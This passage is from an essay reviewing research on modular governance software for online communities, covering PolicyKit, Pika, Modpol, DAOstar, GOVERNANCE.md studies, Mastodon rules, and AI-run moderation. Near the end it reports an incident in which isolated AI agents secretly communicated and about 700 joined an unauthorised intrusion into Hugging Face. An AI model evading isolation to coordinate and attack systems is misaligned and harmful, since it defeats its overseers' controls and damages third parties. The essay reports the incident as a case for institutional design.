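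The Gateway does part of what "Modular Politics" proposed for an open standard, but it is a single open-source program with its own list of connections, not a public specification. A common command for starting a vote is useful, but it falls far short of a common format that would let communities exchange juries or legislatures.

DAOstar looks more like a standard for DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), groups that manage money and make decisions through programs on a blockchain. Several suppliers of DAO software had already adopted modular designs. Aragon, for instance, rebuilt its tools around a core to which communities can add governance applications. Metagov brought such organisations together in DAOstar to develop shared standards, so that DAOs could reuse each other's tools and exchange data. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry on Metagov, *a laboratory for digital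 governance*, mentions work towards an ERC, the usual form for a standard on the Ethereum blockchain.

This standard for DAOs follows the method that *Modular Politics* recommended, but it serves the communities that need it least and does not help the members of an ordinary forum. Schneider points out that shared ownership is the default on blockchains, and that nothing else there works without some form of joint government. His main example of modular design outside blockchains is Decidim, a platform that cities use to consult residents and that has a growing library of modules. Decidim and Aragon show that modular governance software is practical, but not that the paper influenced them.

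The same directory entry, last modified in May 2026, lists Metagov as still active. It includes PolicyKit among Metagov's projects, alongside several on public AI, but omits the Gateway, Modpol and DAOstar. This outside directory may be incomplete, and a listing there does not show that anyone uses PolicyKit. Sources also differ on whether PolicyKit's Discord connection is finished. The 2020 paper counted it as finished, PolicyKit's later code page describes it as in development, and PolicyKit's documentation includes examples for it. The popular repositories among the 50 on Metagov's GitHub page include a template for DAO constitutions and an investment contract for DAOs.

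The ratings below concern what each system can do, whether or not many communities use it.

| System | Modularity | Expressiveness | Portability | Interoperability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyKit | Partial: policies can share code, but conflicts need manual work | High for rules that respond to events | Partial: each platform needs its own connection | Partial: mainly through the Gateway |
| Pika | High: users combine ready-made parts | Partial: no rules about continuing states | Low: Slack only | Low: Slack only |
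| Modpol | High: modules can call other modules | High in principle: programmers can add modules | Partial: separate core, incomplete Mastodon version | Low: no demonstrated link between platforms |
| Metagov Gateway | Partial: connects existing tools | Depends on the tools | Partial: common commands across services | High: a vote on one service can release money on another |
| DAOstar | Not its main aim | Not its main aim | Partial: DAOs only | Partial: DAOs only |

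## How researchers have used and questioned the proposal

Later works cite *Modular Politics* as a diagnosis of what community software lacks, a design to build from, or the start of a research programme. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, use it in the first two ways. They cite it in arguing that legal, technical and cultural defaults leave most open-source projects under their founders' control, and later list it as a "general online governance specification" alongside PolicyKit. Neither use quite fits, because *Modular Politics* has no data of its own on open-source projects and its design is only a sketch. Zhang and Frey co-wrote both papers, so these citations show that they still hold their view, but not that other people have adopted it.

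Schneider's lab listed the paper's design goals as principles for governance tools when it announced Modpol on the University of Colorado Boulder website. A separate project, Network Nations, writes that *Modular Politics* directly informs its plan for a stack of layers that handle identity, money, voting and disputes. In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider describes *Modular Politics* as Metagov's initial research paper and recalls that the group grew from five people writing it to more than a thousand sharing an online space.

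### How open-source constitutions grow

Noori and colleagues studied how open-source projects move from a founder's rule to government by the community. Many projects on GitHub, the most widely used site for open-source code, keep a constitution in a plain text file called GOVERNANCE.md. Because the file is stored with the code, Git records every change to it, and other projects can easily copy it. The team collected 710 projects with a governance file and compared the first and latest versions for the 637 that had at least two usable versions.

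To compare them, the team used institutional grammar, Ostrom and Sue Crawford's method for analysing written rules. In the sentence "The technical committee must ratify the development roadmap", the role is the technical committee, the action is ratifying, and "must" makes it an obligation. Software extracted these parts from each file. The team sorted the roles into 20 types, such as maintainers and steering committees, and the actions into seven, such as appointing people or sharing information. A type counted only if it appeared in at least two statements.

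Later versions are almost always longer, and a longer document tends to mention more roles even if the government has not changed. The team therefore repeated the count with equal numbers of statements drawn from each version.

| | Projects compared | First version | Latest version | Gain | Gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of role | 244 | 3.46 | 3.95 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Types of action | 266 | 3.86 | 4.46 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

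Length accounts for more than half of each gain. The rest is probably not due to chance (the 95% confidence intervals are 0.09 to 0.35 for roles and 0.13 to 0.33 for actions), but it is small, equal to one extra type of role for every four or five projects.

The rules also became slightly more evenly spread across types. Noori and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each type's share of the statements. For roles, the score is 0 if every rule concerns the same role and 2 if the rules are divided equally among four. The average for roles rose from 1.78 to 1.87, roughly equivalent to going from 3.4 equally prominent roles to 3.6.

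The figure of 637 projects is a little misleading because the main comparisons use only the 279 whose first and latest versions date from different days. Some of those lacked enough usable text for certain measures.

It is also hard to say which rules grew. The share of rules about oversight committees rose from 1.55% to 2.70%, and the share about "the project" in general fell from 5.52% to 3.81%. None of the other 18 types of role changed measurably, although the abstract presents rules about relations with other projects as increasing. With 20 types, chance alone would make about one appear to change, and Noori and colleagues acknowledge that some of their results may be false positives. The balance between types of action stayed about the same.

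The result most relevant to *Modular Politics* may be that the share of rules about the project's leader did not change measurably either. Noori and colleagues infer that projects keep their leaders and add new bodies around them. That is plausible, but a count of roles cannot show who holds power, because a file could define six committees and still let the founder overrule them all. The study covers only what projects wrote, so it cannot show whether a project's committees ever met. Its data end in May 2022, before the Pika experiments.

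Noori and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the Modular Politics proposal, say that software for self-governance, including PolicyKit, remains "mostly research products". They add that communities still lack widely available tools for moving to democratic government.

### Whether software is the obstacle

The GitHub projects change their constitutions by adding to them. A modular design suits this, since a community could add a committee by adding a Module, but these projects made their additions in a text file. Other projects have made larger changes with equally ordinary tools. The web framework Django replaced its single-leader model with a core team in 2014 and adopted a more inclusive model in 2020. When the programming language Python needed a new form of government, its developers proposed constitutions through the process they already used for changes to the language.

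Noori and colleagues regard such improvisation as evidence that communities need proper tools. It could equally suggest that projects can manage to share power if they want to, and that most founders and members don't want it enough. Schneider partly agrees, calling the problem cultural as well as technical, "a matter of what we, the users, accept", in a University of Colorado Boulder article (2024). *Modular Politics* also acknowledges that communities will need more than software.

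Schneider gives the fullest reply in *Governable Spaces*, where he admits to coming close to technological determinism, the mistake of treating a technology as the sole cause of how people behave. He answers that tools and habits shape each other. People who have never held a vote in an online group are unlikely to ask for voting software, and without the software they get little practice at holding votes. He draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and concluded that clubs and societies taught Americans to govern themselves. Schneider also cites research showing that people who take part in local democratic activities are more likely to get involved in government. His book does not settle whether voting in a group chat has the same effect.

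Schneider argues that communities need money and legal rights too. In 2018, companies including Uber and Airbnb asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission how they could give stock to their users, and the regulator in effect refused. The next year, Schneider began promoting "exit to community", in which ownership of a startup passes to its users instead of the startup being sold to a larger company or listed on the stock market.

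This makes Schneider's position more plausible but harder to test, because if a governance layer fails, its defenders can blame the law, the owners or the members' lack of practice. Schneider also declines to argue that democratic communities perform better. He writes that his commitment to democracy is "plainly a priori", and that much of what he proposes is untested.

Critics outside the authors' circle have mostly addressed related ideas. An article on the website Resilience that is sympathetic to Schneider argues that DAOs may help people coordinate without making them more democratic, because "user control" can simply mean a smoother market. The same point applies to *Modular Politics*, since a community could assemble an efficient, well-documented set of Modules in which the richest members buy most of the votes.

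### Time and trust

Schneider learned how much time self-government takes after he agreed in 2021 to be a steward of GitcoinDAO, which was taking over the crowdfunding site Gitcoin. Members could delegate their votes to stewards, who were supposed to follow the forum, chat channels and calls. Schneider could not keep up. He remembers voting only in a test poll about pineapple on pizza, and a website published scorecards showing how badly he was doing.

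He had been studying online governance for years, so an ordinary member would probably do no better. Somebody who belonged to 20 groups and spent 15 minutes a week on governance in each would spend five hours a week in total. Noori and colleagues cite a study which found that even on Wikipedia, where many people enjoy this work, a third of policy proposals ended up abandoned.

Schneider sympathizes with critics who consider widespread participation burdensome, elitist or likely to produce uninformed decisions, and he refers readers to the political philosophers Jason Brennan and Phil Parvin. He replies that self-government does not require everybody to vote on everything. A community can elect representatives, appoint trustees or draw juries by lot. This is a good reply, because juries can require little of each member. If a group of 3,000 people drew a new jury of five every day, each member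 would serve about once every 20 months. But a jury does not help people decide which of 20 groups deserves their attention, and Schneider writes that he can only guess at how to make many overlapping governments manageable.

Trust is harder to design for, since a community can follow its procedures perfectly and still consist of people who dislike each other. In University of Colorado Boulder's *How to Build Governable Spaces for Online Communities*, Schneider recalls the mutual-aid groups that formed early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Disagreements broke up most of the ones he heard about once the excitement or the donations ran out. He recommends that every group agree on a code of conduct, a way of making decisions and a way of settling disputes. When he starts a class or a new group, he shares a standard code and invites everyone to edit it, so that the members have at least discussed the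 rules before anybody breaks one.

Schneider expects a group to rely mostly on its culture, with such rules mattering when that culture breaks down. He does not claim that the rules create trust. On this view, a governance layer is a kind of insurance, and a jury that nobody has used for a year may still be worth having. That is a reasonable defence of procedure, but it does not explain why so few communities have adopted a governance layer.

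### Many servers, many governments

*Social.Wiki* (Henderson, Klokmose and colleagues, 2026) tackles the problem of ownership that *Modular Politics* left unsolved. It describes a prototype web on which nobody owns the sites. Any visitor can edit a site's content, appearance or functions, and each edit creates a new version on a server the editor chooses, so no single person can switch the whole thing off.

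Vandalism is a danger, so each visitor chooses a policy that determines which version of a site they see. Henderson and colleagues call this plural governance. The default policy resembles Wikipedia's system, in which trusted editors can restrict who may change a site. Visitors can replace the default for their whole browser, and a site can apply its own policy. For example, one site for personal homepages uses a policy that shows only edits by each page's "owner". At a hackathon, participants took two hours to build sites that included a messenger and event scheduler for a housing cooperative. Henderson and colleagues supplied a prompt that lets people with little programming experience edit sites with AI tools.

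This resembles *Modular Politics* in letting people choose and replace their institutions, but individuals make the choice rather than groups. If the sculpture group's jury removed a picture under plural governance, a member who disagreed could switch to a policy that still showed it. This seems an improvement if the complaint is about taste, but not if the picture is a private photograph of another member. Members also cannot each choose their own policy on how to spend a shared bank account. Individual sites can make internal rules about such matters, but visitors can edit those rules too. In Schneider and Frey's terms, Social.Wiki makes exit very easy but leaves each site to work out how to give people an effective voice.

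Larger-scale evidence comes from Mastodon, which is already polycentric because its thousands of servers make their own rules and can exchange posts or cut each other off. In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) collected 28,910 rules in August 2024 from 6,660 servers, which ranged in size from one user to more than two million. They left out the default server, mastodon.social, because they considered it atypical.

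Muralidharan and colleagues found that rules on servers of every size focused most on harassment, hate speech and illegal content. Larger servers had more rules, covering a wider range of topics, but these were harder to read. A server's connections to others mattered much less than its size. Researchers had already seen the same growth in rules on Reddit, a centralised platform. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that size constrains self-governance in basic ways, whatever the platform's architecture.

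That conclusion matters for *Modular Politics*, which assumes that a different architecture would change how communities govern themselves. But the comparison does not really test this assumption. Mastodon and Reddit differ in who owns the computers, but both follow the permissions model, and administrators and moderators run communities on them in much the same way. That could explain why their rules are similar. The study also compares servers at one moment, so it does not show how any server's rules changed as it grew. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that written rules don't fully reveal how moderators behave.

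The results are more encouraging for portability. If the people running thousands of separate servers worry about the same few problems, many of them could use a good procedure for handling harassment that was developed on one server.

### AI agents as servants, moderators and members

Bots already do much of the routine work in online communities, such as greeting newcomers and removing spam. In *Modular Politics* a bot can be a User, subject to an Org's rules, but somebody still has to decide how it should behave, usually an outside developer or the few members who can program. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026), including Zhang, built a system that lets the whole community decide how its bots behave.

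Botender works with bots that run on large language models, so members can write a bot's instructions in ordinary English. A member proposes a change, others edit and test it, and they deploy it when enough of them agree. People tend to test an instruction only on the situation they had in mind, so Botender generates other situations, shows how the bot would respond, and prompts members to vote on and discuss the result. For example, if the sculpture group told its bot to welcome every newcomer warmly, a useful test would be a newcomer whose first post broke the rule against obscene pictures, because members who had agreed on the instruction might disagree about that case.

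In an online experiment, participants found these cases better than standard test cases for seeing how to improve the bot and bringing out disagreements. Kuo and colleagues then ran Botender on six Discord servers for five days, and members used it to adapt bots to their needs and norms. This trial took place in real communities, unlike Pika's laboratory studies, but five days is too short to show whether members would keep taking part once the novelty wore off.

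Botender also governs only the bot. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) warn communities against going further and relying on an AI model to moderate for them based on their rules. The paper presents an argument, not an experiment, and does not cite *Modular Politics*, but it concerns the same kind of community.

They point out that a model gives its developer's instructions priority over those of its users, so a community's rules apply only where they don't conflict with instructions that the community did not write. An Org has the same problem when it inherits restrictions from its Instance, but its members can at least expect the software to apply the remaining rules exactly, whereas a language model may misread them.

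Neumann and colleagues also worry that a community's knowledge of itself would fade if an AI model applied its rules. Volunteer moderators learn about their community by applying its rules, and they use what they learn to improve them. With an AI model, members may even start rewriting rules to suit the model. Members of the sculpture group, for example, found their most ambiguous rules by looking at how juries had voted. An AI moderator could produce similar figures, but these would reflect the model's difficulty with the rules rather than disagreement among members. Neumann and colleagues recommend that AI only assist human moderators and that members be able to appeal. Botender's discussions might preserve some of what moderators learn, but only for the cases members discuss.

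Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (November 2026) considers communities whose members are AI agents. It opens with an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly working in isolation, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Törnberg argues that making each agent safe will not be enough, and that researchers also need to design the institutions in which agents work together.

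Törnberg builds on Ostrom, including the IAD framework, but does not cite *Modular Politics*. Törnberg proposes seven principles, including that agents should contribute to the services they use, an independent party should hear appeals against decisions, and the institution should revise rules that have bad effects. Törnberg also designed and runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents that applies several of these principles. Its constitution is machine-readable, and a public log records its decisions. Under a proposed credit system, an agent's operator would earn the right to submit papers by contributing adequate reviews.

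The paper reports no results from the journal, but it proposes an experiment that would be very difficult with people. A researcher could give identical groups of agents the same tasks under different rules and compare the outcomes. This could settle, at least for agents, the question of cause and effect that the Minecraft study left open. Törnberg cautions that lessons from human institutions may not hold for AI, since agents can be copied or replaced and may respond oddly to incentives. These differences would also make it risky to apply the experiment's results to people.

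Törnberg's agents would also have less freedom than the members of a guild. Humans would set the goals and decide which risks were acceptable, and the agents would choose only how to pursue those goals.
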